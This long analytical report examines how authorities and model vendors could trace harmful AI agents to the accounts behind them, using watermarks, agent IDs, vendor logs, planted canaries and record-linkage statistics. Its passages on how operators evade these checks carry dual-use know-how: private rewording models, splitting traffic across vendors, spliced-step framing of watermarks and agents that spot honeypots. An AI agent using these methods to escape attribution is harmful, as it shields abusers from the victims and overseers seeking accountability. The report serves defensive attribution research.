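
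Customer-number watermarks answer the objection about accounts, but the vendor still controls the link. *QuantileMark* (2026), which proposes another such scheme, notes that the embedded number is meaningless to outsiders and that only the vendor can extract it and connect it to a user. These watermarks are most useful when the vendor no longer has its own copy of the text, because reading the number requires only the key and a list of customers. Even an intact number identifies the account that generated the text, not the person who sent it, because anyone who receives marked text can pass it on. *Majority Bit-Aware Watermarking For Large Language Models* (2025) advises against using a detected watermark as the only evidence in high-stakes cases.

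Chocron and colleagues also undervalue watermarks that identify only the model. An authority often does not know which vendor to ask, and such a watermark can identify the vendor. European rules are making this more practical. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), under the EU's final code of practice on AI-generated content, providers are to watermark free-form text longer than 200 tokens and must give law enforcement free access to a detector. By 2 February 2027, they must also make their detectors work together, so that people need not try each vendor's in turn.

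The European Commission describes the code as voluntary, but the transparency duties behind it are law. The marking duty has applied since 2 December 2026 to systems that were on the market before August. The code does not make the watermark a customer identifier. According to PLMJ, a Portuguese law firm, the code recommends adding further metadata only if it contains no personal data. The 200-token threshold also excludes most commands and many messages, so a customer-retention agent could harass someone for weeks without writing anything long enough to be marked under the code.

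### Identifiers attached before the agent acts

Operators could also identify their agents in advance. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes identity binding and agent IDs for this purpose. Identity binding confirms who a person or company is and links that identity to an agent or its actions, much as a vehicle registry links a licence plate to a driver. An agent ID is a unique identifier for one running instance of an agent, protected by cryptography so that others cannot easily copy it. An intermediary could keep the person's or company's identity private and release it under set conditions, as internet providers do with subscriber details in criminal investigations.

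A service that requires a login can already attribute an agent's actions to the user who logged in, often through OAuth, a system that lets a program act for a user without the user's password. But Chan and colleagues point out that the credential works for only one service and may identify the user only by a pseudonym. It also cannot connect an agent to the sub-agents it creates. An agent ID could, which would help when one agent gives work to another that runs under a different account.

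Signed web requests put an identifier into ordinary traffic. The agent's program signs each request with a private key, and the website checks the signature with the matching public key. The signature identifies whoever holds the private key. If a company runs a browsing service for many customers and signs all their requests with one key, the website's operator learns only the company's name and needs the company's records to find the customer. The Chinese system that He and colleagues describe avoids this step by giving each agent its own key.

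Standards for tying agents to people are at an early stage. Beyer's *Problem Statement for Human‑Anchored Agent Identity, Delegation, and Provenance* (2026) is a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body. According to the draft, existing systems authenticate software, devices and network endpoints but do not record which human authorised an agent, what that human allowed it to do, or which copies of it are legitimate. The draft defines no protocol, and it expired on 3 October 2026.

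Adoption also depends on the services that receive agent IDs, because an ID is useful only if they can recognise it. Chan and colleagues expect that services which deal only with agents could refuse those without IDs. A website that also serves ordinary software would find this harder, because ordinary programs have no agent IDs and a malicious agent can pass for one.

All these methods work best for operators who want to be found. The operator of the misconfigured price-monitoring agent would gladly sign its requests, and the overloaded service could then contact the operator within minutes. An unsigned contact address in each request would work nearly as well for such an honest operator. A scammer, however, will omit the identifier, steal someone else's or register through a front.

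An owner can also hide an identifier in the agent's choices. When an agent has several reasonable next steps, *AgentMark* (2026) encodes a number in the choice between them without changing the probability of each step. This suits attribution in that victims often see the agent's actions but not the model's wording. However, the owner has to install the mark, and its main purpose is to let owners prove that a run came from their agent.

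These marks also take many actions to read. Ji, Wan and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Semantic Behavioral Watermarking* that recovering a 128-bit identifier takes at least 422 steps. Their own scheme groups tools by meaning, so a renamed tool normally stays in its group. It can therefore detect an owner's mark after someone has reworded the names and descriptions of the agent's tools. Across five models on one benchmark, it detected the mark in 49% to 66% of cases after rewording, compared with 5% to 17% for a scheme tied to exact names. Each case pooled 20 separate runs, and the false-positive rate was 1%.

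Ji and colleagues also tested whether an attacker could frame the owner. When the scheme's secret key was detailed enough, attackers who had to choose new actions succeeded about as often as they would by chance. But attackers who copied steps from the owner's runs and chained them into new sequences passed as the owner in 76% to 98% of cases, a problem the paper leaves unsolved.

### How long the vendor's half lasts

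A vendor can search only the text it has kept. Retention depends on the vendor, the product and the contract, and each arrangement has a different effect on linking an agent's actions to an account.

If a vendor deleted inputs and outputs after 30 days, a search on 20 July in the Hugging Face case would have covered the whole July intrusion but not the activity of 13 May, which an outside researcher brought to light in September. When a complaint comes late, it may be impossible to link the session to a customer, even though the customer's account and payment records still exist. The authority would then know that one of the vendor's customers was probably responsible, but not which one.

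If the vendor deletes the text of each call but keeps its time and account, it can still look for accounts whose calls match the timing of the agent's actions. Many accounts match a single action, but far fewer match a long, irregular series. However, the vendor cannot check what the calls were about.

Under a zero-retention contract, the vendor agrees not to keep the customer's inputs and outputs after answering a call. A later search therefore finds nothing, even if the text was distinctive or deliberately planted. If the contract allows it, the vendor could still check new calls for a described piece of text as it processes them and record only the matches, but this would work only while the agent is still running. A customer number in the output's watermark would also still identify the account, provided that the victim has a long enough, unedited text.

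When a customer buys model access through a reseller, linking an agent's actions to that customer requires the logs of both the host and the reseller. If the host keeps the text and the reseller keeps only times and request numbers, their combined logs can still identify the customer. If the host has a zero-retention contract with the reseller, the text survives only if the reseller stored it. An authority that approaches the host first may learn only which reseller to ask, and by then the reseller may have deleted its logs.

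The EU code does little to preserve vendors' records. According to Freshfields, the first draft required internal logging "where necessary", but the final version makes it optional. Vendors also have reasons to keep less. Google stopped storing Android users' location history after receiving many warrants to identify people who had been near a given place, and Pfefferkorn asks what changes would leave OpenAI similarly unable to answer a request based on prompts. A vendor that made such changes would protect its customers from overbroad searches, but it could no longer find the customer whose agent was doing harm.

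## Planting a signal and searching the vendor's log

Chocron and colleagues designed their protocol to make a running agent leave a fresh, recognisable entry in the vendor's log. The authority plants marks called canaries in content that the agent will read, then asks vendors which sessions contain them.

### Decoy documents

The idea comes from bait that defenders leave for human intruders. *Baiting Inside Attackers Using Decoy Documents* (Bowen, Hershkop and colleagues, 2009) credits the first use of such bait on computers to Cliff Stoll, who planted bogus classified files for German hackers at Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory and attached alarms to them. The system described in the paper mass-produced realistic decoy receipts and tax documents containing logins for email and bank accounts that the defenders watched. Some files also carried a beacon, hidden content that contacted a server when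 someone opened the file. These files also contained a hidden string of words unique to the file's creator, which a network monitor could recognise if somebody sent the file out of the organisation.

To test the bait, Bowen and colleagues posted logins for baited machines on web forums. Twenty people accessed the machines in the first week, and five set off an alarm by using or changing a planted password. We don't know how many of the other fifteen were merely curious, so the test doesn't measure how often the bait detects thieves.

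In most of these designs, the alarm sends a network address to whoever set the trap, but an agent's address usually leads only to a relay. The hidden string is the closest precursor of a canary because a monitor elsewhere recognises it, so it needs no alarm of its own. Chocron and colleagues in effect put that monitor in the vendor's log, where each entry has an account attached. The agent only has to read the string, without opening a booby-trapped file or using a stolen password.

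Both kinds of bait depend on the reader's software. Bowen and colleagues' beacons mostly worked on Windows but sent no signal in Google Docs, OpenOffice or Apple's Preview. A canary reaches the vendor only if the agent's program passes it to the model.

### Lexical and semantic canaries

A lexical canary is a distinctive sequence of tokens that the vendor finds by exact matching, sometimes after standardizing details such as spacing. Chocron and colleagues give the example of a reference code, RMA-7T4Q19, in a message to a support agent. A random code is very unlikely to match by coincidence, since eight characters drawn from the digits and the upper- and lower-case letters allow about 218 trillion combinations.

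A semantic canary is a property of the content that a classifier can recognise regardless of the exact wording. One example is a habit of interrupting sentences with asides in brackets. Someone asking a gym's sales agent about membership might put a differently worded aside in every reply, and the classifier would look for the habit. The paper lists 30 such habits for conversations and 28 properties for web pages. Most of the web page properties are subjects or types of page, such as a library catalogue, a login screen or a site about a niche hobby.

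An authority can invent a lexical canary on the spot, because the vendor needs only the string. A semantic canary takes more preparation, because the classifiers in these experiments have a separate output for each property and learn it from examples. The authority and the vendor would have to agree on the list of properties before any incident, and every vendor that might receive a request would need a classifier for those properties.

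### The protocol, step by step

Suppose someone receiving guilt-laden messages from the customer-retention agent complains to the messaging platform's abuse team, which acts as the authority.

1. The authority chooses a set N of possible canaries that would look natural in the setting. Here N could be the 30 writing habits.
2. It secretly draws k of them at random. With k = 5, the draw K might be asides in brackets, exact figures, named places, appeals to authority, and saying what something is not before saying what it is.
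3. It places the draw in content that the agent will read. A language model rewrites the recipient's next replies, so that one now begins: "I'm not after a discount, I'm after some quiet. I cancelled at your Leeds branch (in the rain, as it happens) 23 days ago."
4. It notes the time at which the agent takes in the content.
5. It sends K and a short search window around that time to each vendor that might host the model.
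6. Each vendor checks the sessions in the window and picks out those that contain at least m of the k canaries. It ranks them by strength of match for its reviewers, who may find that there are none.

When an operator is not trying to hide, Chocron and colleagues recommend a single random string, so k and m are both 1. The larger draw is meant for operators who filter or reword what their agents read, and for cases where a random string would look out of place.

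Requiring only m of the k canaries allows for some being lost before the detector can find them. If k is 5 and the detector finds each canary 90% of the time, independently of the others, it will find all five in 59% of marked sessions, at least four in 92% and at least three in 99%. Real losses tend not to be independent, since a program that shortens long messages may cut several canaries at once. A lower m also makes the detector match more unmarked sessions by mistake.

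The random draw acts as a label for the case. There are 142,506 ways to draw five habits from thirty, so two investigations in the same window would almost never draw the same five. They would share three or more about 2% of the time, though, and if m were 3, each search would then tend to return the other investigation's agent.

An agent's program normally resends the whole conversation with every call, so a canary the agent read once appears in each later call of the session until the program trims the history. If the vendor misses the first call, it can still find the canary in the next.

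### Getting the agent to read it

Direct placement works when the authority can contact the agent. A recipient can answer a message, a caller can talk to a telephone agent, and the owner of an overloaded service can change the data it returns. The authority then knows when it sent the content, but the agent may read it much later. An agent that wakes every four hours, as many on Moltbook do, can leave a reply unread for most of that time. If the log search has to cover all four hours, it includes 240 times as many calls as a one-minute search would at steady traffic.

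Indirect placement is for agents that choose their own contacts. The authority has to predict where the agent will go next and put the canary there in advance. Chocron and colleagues distinguish agents by how predictable their paths are. A program that keeps polling one address, a crawler working through a catalogue and an attacker working through a list of employees are all easy to anticipate. If an agent merely favours a certain kind of organisation, the authority has to guess among many possible targets. At each place it chooses, the authority attaches a trigger, such as server code that records each time a planted file is read, and uses the recorded time to search the vendor's log.

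If the prediction is wrong, the agent never reads the canary. The trigger does not fire, and a search would return nothing because no session contains the planted content. The authority misses the chance of a match but does not get a false match.

That reasoning holds only if nobody else reads the planted content. In the online shop example, Birch's shopping assistant also visited page 61, so Birch's session contained the code QX-7718. The shop's server could avoid this by generating a new code for each visit. If the scraper had received QX-7718 and Birch's assistant QX-7719, a search for the first code would not have returned Birch. The shop would still need to identify which visit was the scraper's, and here the request for page 62 five seconds later would identify it.

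This remedy suits lexical canaries, which take almost no effort to make. Rewriting a page around a new set of topics for every visitor would be much harder. Even one rewritten version could be a nuisance, because a school that added gambling content to its website to trace an agent would also show it to parents. Bowen and colleagues called for non-interference, meaning that legitimate users should be able to find their real documents as easily as before. An authority could meet this requirement by showing the altered page only to visitors it already suspects.

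Attack agents may also avoid the bait. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) mentions one that identified open-source honeypots, or decoy machines, in 97% of cases when its prompt listed the telltale signs and in 19% when it did not. A canary in a real file on a real server avoids this problem, but it works only if the agent opens the file. There is little evidence on how often planted material attracts such agents. *Optional Traps* (2026) points out that few studies of decoys against language-model agents include an equally secure system without decoys for comparison.

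Some of the programs that run agents also hide passwords and keys from the model. Pasquini and colleagues use this to tell the programs apart, because if an agent tries to log in with a masked password, its program must have masked it. A canary that looks like a password may therefore never reach the vendor, but an order number probably will.

Their decoys could also help with the fifth step of the protocol. The decoys make an agent do something revealing before it gets what it is seeking, such as filling in a written change record before a server releases its credentials. The researchers used the agent's writing, and any model name it declared, to pick the right model out of 15 about 90% of the time. This does not identify an account, but an authority could use it to decide which vendor to ask first. It would help less with an open-weight model, since several companies may host the same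 one.

### Results when the operator does not resist

In conversations, exact search recovered every kind of lexical canary that Chocron and colleagues planted, both natural-looking reference codes and random strings. This was expected because the agents passed messages to the model unchanged, so the test mostly confirms that exact search can find a string that is in the log.

Web pages are a harder test because agents' programs usually clean them up before the model sees them. Some programs strip the page down to its text, some convert it to a simpler format, and some have another language model extract what seems important. Chocron and colleagues ran marked pages through seven such processes. They tried 12 canaries in the visible text and 18 in the page's code, most of them invisible to an ordinary reader. The first version of their paper gives a full table, from which these rows are taken:

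| Canary | Text only | Cleaned page code | Extraction by a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented ISBN, visible | 100.0% | 99.7% | 84.5% |
| Support case number, visible | 99.3% | 99.1% | 70.1% |
| Coded filename, visible | 99.4% | 99.3% | 52.4% |
| Code in a hidden text element | 100.0% | 99.7% | 40.0% |
| Build number in the page's metadata | 0.0% | 0.0% | 11.6% |
| Code in a programmer's comment | 0.0% | 100.0% | 2.5% |

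The percentages are the share of canaries still present after processing. Every visible canary in the paper's chart survives extraction by a language model more than 60% of the time, but the chart omits some of the weaker ones. In the full table, the coded filename and a visible trace number, at 58.8%, fall below 60%. The practical advice is still sound. An authority that does not know how an agent reads pages should put the canary in visible text, preferably in something a summary would keep.

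Semantic canaries do less well, as expected of a method that relies on a classifier's judgement. With five canaries in each marked session, the vendor's search found 96.9% of marked web pages and 96.4% of both marked conversations and marked hacking sessions, in which an agent tried to break into small practice websites. The search also wrongly matched 10.6% of unmarked web pages, 1.5% of unmarked conversations and 3.6% of unmarked hacking sessions. At a vendor with many thousands of sessions in the window, even the lowest of these rates would hide the right session among many false matches.

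The web figure is much worse than the one in the paper's first version, where false matches among about 7,000 unmarked documents almost disappeared once the search required two of five canaries. The earlier canaries were 15 contrived layouts, such as a page with a countdown banner and a low-stock warning. The current list includes news articles, online shops and pages full of menus, which make up much of the web. This change probably explains some of the increase in false matches, and it makes the newer figure the better guide to what a vendor would face with canaries of this kind.

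The test collections are small. According to the first version, a language model wrote 50 conversations for each of 42 scenarios, half of them ordinary business and half scams, harassment and the like. A tenth of these 2,100 conversations went into the final test. The web pages came from a sample of 10,000 English pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and the hacking sessions took place on 15 practice websites.

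The hacking result at k = 5 comes from only about 28 marked sessions, so 96.4% means that 27 were found and one was missed. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 82% to 99%. Chocron and colleagues also discarded any rewritten page in which the detector could find none of the planted properties, and they chose a threshold after seeing the results for the whole range. Both choices make the results look better than they otherwise would. An authority could legitimately check its own pages in the same way before using them, but only if the vendor let it use the detector.

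The experiments also provide little evidence about very long sessions. A longer text is more likely to show any given habit by accident. The first version of the paper paired marked conversations with unmarked ones of the same number of turns, using 20 canaries per session. In chats of 12 turns, a threshold of seven kept the false-positive rate to about 1%, and the search found nearly every marked session. In forum threads of 40 posts, keeping the same rate required a threshold of about 13, and the search found only 73% of marked sessions. An agent that has worked through dozens of web pages in one session will have read far more text than either of these contains, and nobody has measured how many of the listed properties its log entries would contain by chance.

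### The cost of the search

The vendor searches only the sessions active in the window, so the search time depends on how many there were, not on how many months of logs it holds. Chocron and colleagues timed searches for exact strings in collections of 2,000 to 13,000 sessions and found that the time rose in proportion to the number of sessions. Searching the tokens the model received took about half as long as searching the characters.

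A token search can miss the planted code because a model's tokeniser may split the same code differently depending on the characters next to it. The vendor therefore has to search for the code together with its surroundings. If the agent's program changes those surroundings, for instance by wrapping a web page in another format, the tokens at the edges of the code may change too. A character search would still find the code, and it seems worth using even though it runs at half the speed.

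A window with a million sessions would be 77 times the size of the largest test. The results for exact strings can be extrapolated to that size fairly safely because many machines can each search part of the log. Semantic search needs more computing resources. The vendor can run a small language model over each session's text, as in the web experiment, or reuse the internal values that the hosted model computed when it first read the text. The conversation detector in the first version used the second method, with 6,656 numbers per token. At two bytes per number, storing them would take about 133 megabytes for a session of 10,000 tokens and 133 terabytes for a million such sessions.

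A vendor could cut this to almost nothing by running the detector as each session came in and keeping only the 30 scores. But it would then be constantly profiling the writing habits in every customer's traffic in case an authority asked later. Running the detector only on request, over a window of a few minutes, would be easier to justify to customers, even if the search took longer.

### Gaps in the tests

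No vendor has run the protocol on its own logs. The experiments used synthetic conversations, archived pages and practice websites, and the experimenters prepared both the marked and unmarked sessions. Real logs contain lengthy standing instructions, half-finished jobs, several languages and many agents reading the same popular pages. The vendor's part of the process is also untested, including how quickly a vendor could answer requests and how many it could handle at once.

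Chocron and colleagues also have not tried indirect placement against agents whose next move was uncertain. They used web pages to simulate indirect placement, but the agent's program always received the marked page. The detection rates therefore apply only after the agent has read the canary. If an authority guessed the right location one time in five, a search that found 96.9% of marked sessions would succeed in about 19% of cases. This hardly matters for the harassing agent that answers its mail, but for an intruder moving through a company's network, predicting the path could take most of the effort.

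The experiments also attribute one session at a time, while a scam operation may run hundreds of conversations under a dozen accounts. Each canary would identify the account behind one conversation, and the others would continue. An authority could plant canaries in many conversations and identify the accounts behind them, but it would need other evidence, such as shared payment details, to show that the same operation ran those accounts.

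## How strong a match must be

A vendor that searches its log for planted marks will usually find some accidental matches, so it must decide which matches to trust. Statisticians face a similar decision in record linkage, when they merge two files about the same people, such as a census and a health register, without a shared identity number.

### Links, possible links and non-links

The standard theory comes from Fellegi and Sunter, in *Theory for Record Linkage* (1969), who worked at Canada's national statistics bureau. They take one record from each file and note which details agree, such as surname or address. Let t be the probability of that result if both records describe the same person, and f the probability if they describe different people. The weight of the evidence, in bits, is

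w = log₂(t / f).

Each bit doubles the odds that the records belong together. Splink's *The Fellegi-Sunter model*, a guide to linkage software from the British Ministry of Justice, gives typical values. Two records of one person agree on date of birth about 98% of the time, while two people drawn from a thirty-year age range share a birth date about 0.01% of the time. Agreement on date of birth therefore adds about 13 bits. Agreement on sex adds only about 1 bit, because half of all unrelated pairs also agree.

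Fellegi and Sunter set two cut-offs. They declare a pair a link if it scores above the upper one and a non-link if it scores below the lower one. Anything in between is a possible link, which a clerk checks by hand. They proved that, for any permitted combination of error rates, ranking pairs by t/f leaves clerks the fewest to check.

In a vendor's search, one record is the authority's case, and every session in the log is a candidate for the matching record. The true-positive rate is t and the false-positive rate is f. The vendor acts on a link, sends a possible link to its reviewers, and leaves a non-link unread. The search window is like a block in record linkage. Two files of 100,000 records make ten billion pairs, so Fellegi and Sunter divide the files into blocks and compare records only within corresponding blocks. They miss a true pair if its records fall into different blocks, just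 as a vendor misses a session outside the window.

The protocol's m-of-k rule counts canaries, whereas Fellegi and Sunter's method would add up their weights, so that a rare property counts for more than a common one. The difference probably matters little here, because Chocron and colleagues chose properties that occur about equally often. They used 500 ordinary items to estimate how common each candidate was, then dropped the most common and the rarest. The rarest would have been the strongest evidence, but an operator looking for marks would also have noticed them more easily.

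### One target among 100,000 sessions

Suppose a search window holds 100,000 sessions, one of which belongs to the agent, and the vendor requires at least six of seven planted canaries for a match. In Chocron and colleagues' tests on web pages, this threshold found 76.7% of marked sessions and wrongly matched 0.23% of unmarked ones.

A rate of 0.23% sounds small, but it produces about 230 innocent matches. The chance that any given match is the right one is

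0.767 / (0.767 + 230) ≈ 0.3%.

The same calculation in bits shows how much more evidence the vendor needs. Before the search, the odds against any one session being the right one are 99,999 to 1, so the vendor needs 16.6 bits to reach even odds. A match supplies log₂(0.767 / 0.0023), or 8.4 bits, about half of that. The five-canary settings described earlier find nearly every marked session, but each match supplies fewer bits: 3.2 for web pages, 4.7 for hacking sessions and 6.0 for conversations.

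Each halving of the time window reduces the evidence the vendor needs by one bit. With only 1,000 sessions, a match would be right 25% of the time. If the window has to be widened from one minute to four hours because the agent seldom reads its mail, the vendor needs another 7.9 bits, almost as much evidence as a match provides. The vendor also needs more evidence if the agent may be running elsewhere. If the authority asks four vendors and considers them equally likely to be running the agent, each one needs another 2 bits.

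People searching for something rare tend to overlook its rarity, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) calculates the effect on software that watches a computer network for break-ins. Its example is a small network with 100,000 events a day, two of which are intrusions. If the software catches both and raises a false alarm on one harmless event in 100,000, about 66% of its alarms are real. If it raises a false alarm on one in 1,000, only about 2% are. Missing some intrusions matters much less. At the lower false-alarm rate, software that catches only 70% of intrusions still has 58% real alarms.

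The same is true of the vendor's search. Finding every marked session instead of 76.7% of them would raise the chance that a match is right from 0.33% to 0.43%, while cutting the false-positive rate to a tenth of its current value would raise it to 3.2%.

Axelsson expected security staff to ignore an alarm that was usually false. The evidence came from studies of people who run power stations, mills and ships, because nobody had yet tested this in computer security. A vendor's reviewers have an advantage because they look only after a complaint. But at five minutes a session, reading 230 innocent matches for one complaint would take them 19 hours.

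### How many suspects remain

Privacy researchers use the term "anonymity set" for the people who, as far as an observer can tell, might have carried out an action. In the example, the agent's session is one of 100,000 before the search. The search finds 231 matching sessions, but there is a 23% chance that the agent's session is not among them. The remaining uncertainty is therefore about 10.7 bits, the same as choosing among 1,600 equally likely sessions.

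Attribution identifies accounts, and some accounts run many sessions. If false matches occurred independently, a customer with 1,000 sessions in the window would have a 90% chance of at least one false match. A large customer could appear on lists repeatedly without having done anything wrong, so repeated appearances are poor evidence unless the vendor adjusts for the customer's traffic.

### Why a second match may add little

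The authority can plant canaries in several places, using a fresh random draw each time. If errors were independent, the weights would add up. Requiring a match on two placements would make a reported session right about 53% of the time and reduce the chance of finding the target to 59%. Requiring three would raise the first figure to 99.7% and reduce the second to 45%.

Splitting the results of three placements by the number of matches gives Fellegi and Sunter's three outcomes:

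| Placements matched | Weight (bits) | Chance that the target has this result | Innocent sessions expected | Chance that such a session is the target | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25.1 | 45% | 0.001 | 99.7% | Link |
| 2 | 14.7 | 41% | 1.6 | 21% | Possible link |
| 1 | 4.2 | 12% | 687 | 0.02% | Non-link |
| 0 | −6.3 | 1% | 99,311 | Below 0.0001% | Non-link |

The possible links are worth reading. If reviewers checked sessions that match two of three placements as well as those that match all three, they would see the target 86% of the time, but they would also read one or two innocent sessions.

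These figures depend on the assumption, which Fellegi and Sunter make for convenience, that when two records belong to different people, a chance agreement on one detail doesn't make agreement on another more likely. Families are an obvious exception, because relatives often share both a surname and an address.

Sessions are likely to be an exception too. A session that matched by accident may well be long or cover many kinds of page, and that will still be true when the vendor looks for another draw. Its program also keeps resending the same text to the model, and the vendor's classifier may misread that text the same way each time.

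In Chocron and colleagues' hacking tests, an average of 6.3 of the 28 property detectors fired on a session with no planted canaries. If all the detectors fired independently at that rate, all seven in a random draw would fire about 0.003% of the time. The measured rate was 1.8%, some 600 times higher, although it comes from only 150 sessions. The number of detectors that fire varies widely between sessions. A session that sets off six detectors can never match all seven properties in a draw, whereas one that sets off 20 matches 6.5% of draws. A few sessions that set off many detectors could therefore account for most of the errors. Chocron and colleagues accept that the frequency of each property does not determine how often several occur together, so they rely on measured rates.

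In the example, suppose that 1% of innocent sessions are of this sprawling kind and match any draw 23% of the time, while the rest never match. One placement still produces 230 false matches. With two placements, 53 innocent sessions match both, whereas only 0.5 would be expected if matches were independent. A session that matches both is the right one about 1% of the time, and a session that matches all three is the right one less than 4% of the time. Each match after the first adds only 1.7 bits of evidence.

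However, dependence between placements makes the target easier to keep. If the agent's program either passes on all the planted content or strips it all out, the chance of finding the target stays near 77% no matter how many placements the vendor requires.

A different kind of evidence should therefore strengthen a match more than another draw of the same kind. A long, wide-ranging session may contain many topics and writing habits, but it is unlikely to have produced the same harassing message by chance just before the victim received it.

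### Random identifiers

An exact string can provide far more evidence than a set of properties. In the hacking tests, Chocron and colleagues planted version 4 UUIDs, standard-format identifiers that contain 122 random bits. The chance that a given session contains the same string by coincidence is about 1 in 5 × 10³⁶. A match could in principle provide 122 bits of evidence, while even odds require fewer than 17.

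Innocent sessions can also pick up the string, as Birch's did in the shop example, which limits how strong a match can be in practice. A victim might also paste a strange identifier into a chatbot and ask what it means. If there is a 1% chance that some innocent session in the window contains the string in one of these ways, a match provides at most about 23 bits of evidence. The match is still 99% likely to be right. Using a separate string for each visitor would raise that probability, but using a longer string would not.

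### Matching accounts with language models

A fuller comparison of texts can supply enough evidence to match a pseudonymous account to a person. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) removed names, links and other direct identifiers from accounts on Hacker News, a technology forum. They then matched 987 LinkedIn profiles to Hacker News accounts from a pool of about 89,000.

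A language model summarised what each person had revealed, and a search by meaning narrowed the pool to 100 candidates. Another model chose the best candidate or declined to choose. A more capable model then compared the chosen pair and gave a confidence score. By requiring a higher score, the researchers could trade recall, the share of true pairs found, for precision, the share of reported pairs that were right:

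| Precision | Recall, full method | Recall, search by meaning only |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 54.2% | 26.3% |
| 98% | 50.0% | 16.1% |
| 99% | 45.1% | 4.4% |

At 99% precision in a pool of this size, a match provides about 23 bits of information, compared with 8.4 for the canary search. The match provides more because it is based on everything a person has revealed, while the canary search checks seven properties.

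The method did much worse with less text to compare. Lermen and colleagues also tried to match users' posts in Reddit's largest film forum with the same users' posts in smaller ones, using only the films they discussed. Recall at 99% precision was 2.8%. At 90% precision, recall rose from 3.1% for users with one film in common to 48.1% for those with ten or more. A victim with a long exchange of messages should therefore be much easier to help than one with a single message.

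The number of candidates mattered less. In the LinkedIn test, recall at 90% precision fell from 68.3% with 1,000 candidates to 55.2% with 89,000. Lermen and colleagues extrapolate that it would be about 45% with a million.

Every profile in these tests had a true counterpart in the pool, but a vendor will often receive requests about agents it does not host. Lermen and colleagues examined this situation using Reddit histories they had split in two by date. They estimate that recall would still be about 9% at 90% precision if only one profile in 10,000 had a counterpart. They say this is because a few people are unmistakable and the method can abstain on everyone else.

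That estimate needs more evidence. To reach 90% precision when counterparts are so rare, the method can report a false match for only about one in a million profiles that have no counterpart. The test included 5,000 such profiles, so the method must have made no errors on them at the chosen threshold. But zero errors in 5,000 profiles is also consistent with an error rate of one in 1,700, at which fewer than 2% of reported matches would be right.

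Chocron and colleagues did not test this kind of comparison. A vendor could compare each of the roughly 231 sessions left by a canary search with everything the victim had recorded. Agents built from the same template lack the life histories that make forum users recognisable. But the vendor may have the exact words the victim received, which Lermen and colleagues' models did not have.

### Matching the threshold to the action

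Chocron and colleagues propose that the vendor give its reviewers a ranked list, and they argue that its thresholds must fit the consequences of a false match. The first version of their paper compared this to intrusion detection, where people check the alarms, and ruled out fully automatic enforcement.

The effect of the consequences can be put in bits. Let r be the harm done by acting against the wrong account, divided by the benefit of acting against the right one. Action is worthwhile when the odds that the account is right exceed r. With 100,000 sessions in the window, this takes 16.6 + log₂ r bits. The values of r below are only illustrations:

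| Action | r | Lowest acceptable chance of being right | Weight needed (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send a warning | 1/10 | 9% | 13.3 |
| Suspend the account | 20 | 95% | 20.9 |
| Disclose the customer's name | 1,000 | 99.9% | 26.6 |

If errors were independent, a session that matched two of three placements would justify a warning, and one that matched all three would justify a suspension but not quite disclosure.

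A mistaken warning takes up only a few minutes of an innocent customer's time. But warning a scammer mainly reveals the investigation, so a warning in a suspected scam has little benefit and should require a stronger match. Suspending an account also stops its other work, so a vendor could first slow down or pause the session in question. Disclosure is the hardest step to justify because it cannot be undone, whatever legal standard a court would apply.

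A match must be strong even if people review it, because reviewers make mistakes too. *Record Linkage*, a set of seminar slides on the Basque statistics office's website, reports a false-match rate of 5% for clerks working alone, compared with 0.5% in 1988 and 0.2% in 1990, when computers did most of the work. If a vendor's reviewers wrongly accepted 5% of the innocent sessions in the example, they would pass 11 or 12 of them, along with at most one correct session. They would do better to compare a session's outputs with the victim's record than to look at the canaries again, since the canaries put the innocent sessions on the list.

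The published tests are too small to support the higher thresholds. Even if the search found every marked session, 26.6 bits would require a false-positive rate of about one in 100 million. Demonstrating that rate would take about 300 million unmarked sessions without an error. A vendor could run such a test on its own logs by searching past windows for random draws that nobody had planted, since every match would be false. Searching the same sessions for two unplanted draws would also measure how often false matches coincide. The vendor would still have to estimate the risk from innocent readers like Birch separately for each case.

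## What the operator, the vendor and the authority are assumed to do

The false and missed matches described so far happen by chance, but an operator who knows about canaries can cause both on purpose. Chocron and colleagues therefore set out what each party can do and what the others must trust it to do.

### The operator

Chocron and colleagues assume no cooperation from the operator. The operator's program handles all incoming content and can delete, reword or replace any of it before the model sees it. The operator may also know N, the whole set of possible canaries. Only the vendor's log and K, the few canaries that the authority picked at random for this case, stay hidden from the operator.

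An operator who learned the draw could remove the planted canaries and nothing else. A leak of the draw does the most damage before the agent reads the content. By the time the authority sends K to the vendors, the marked text is usually in a log, so a leak then would matter mainly if the authority reused the draw. An unmarked copy of the same page could also reveal the draw, so the authority should prefer pages that the agent has not visited before.

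The protocol covers open-weight models when a company such as OpenRouter or Fireworks AI hosts them. If the operator runs the agent's model on private hardware, there is no log of it to search, and the same goes for a privately run model that rewords incoming content. In the web tests in the first version of the paper, GPT-4o-mini, which OpenAI hosts, did the rewording. A real operator who did the same would send OpenAI every marked page in its original wording, under an account. To hide, an operator therefore needs to run the rewording model privately, which is not difficult. The conversation tests used Qwen 2.5-7B, an open-weight model that runs on a good home computer.

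Using several vendors at once can make an agent easier or harder to identify. If the agent's program sends the whole conversation to each vendor, all their logs will contain the canaries. If it divides the content, each vendor might not receive enough of them. Suppose each of seven canaries goes to one of two vendors at random, and a match takes five. The chance that either vendor receives at least five is only 45%. The vendors could add up their counts, but the protocol has no step for that. Dividing the content also has a drawback for the operator, because each model works from only part of the conversation.

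### The vendor

Chocron and colleagues assume that the vendor searches faithfully, links each session to the right account and keeps the request secret from the operator. The vendor must also still have the text. Their model excludes a compromised or colluding vendor. A vendor that wanted to protect a large customer could answer "no match", and the authority could not tell this from an honest answer. The authority could at least run spot checks by operating a few agents under accounts it knows and asking the vendor to find them.

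The secrecy assumption conflicts with vendors' published policies. OpenAI tells users about a government demand for their data before disclosing anything, unless the law forbids it or there are exceptional circumstances, such as danger to someone or a compromised account. It may also tell them about a request only to preserve data. Anthropic has a similar rule, and it generally asks governments that want data on an API or enterprise customer to contact the customer first. The protocol is designed for agents that reach their model through an API, so Anthropic would make this request about many of the operators the protocol is meant to find. The authority could not comply, because it is asking the vendor precisely because it does not know who the customer is.

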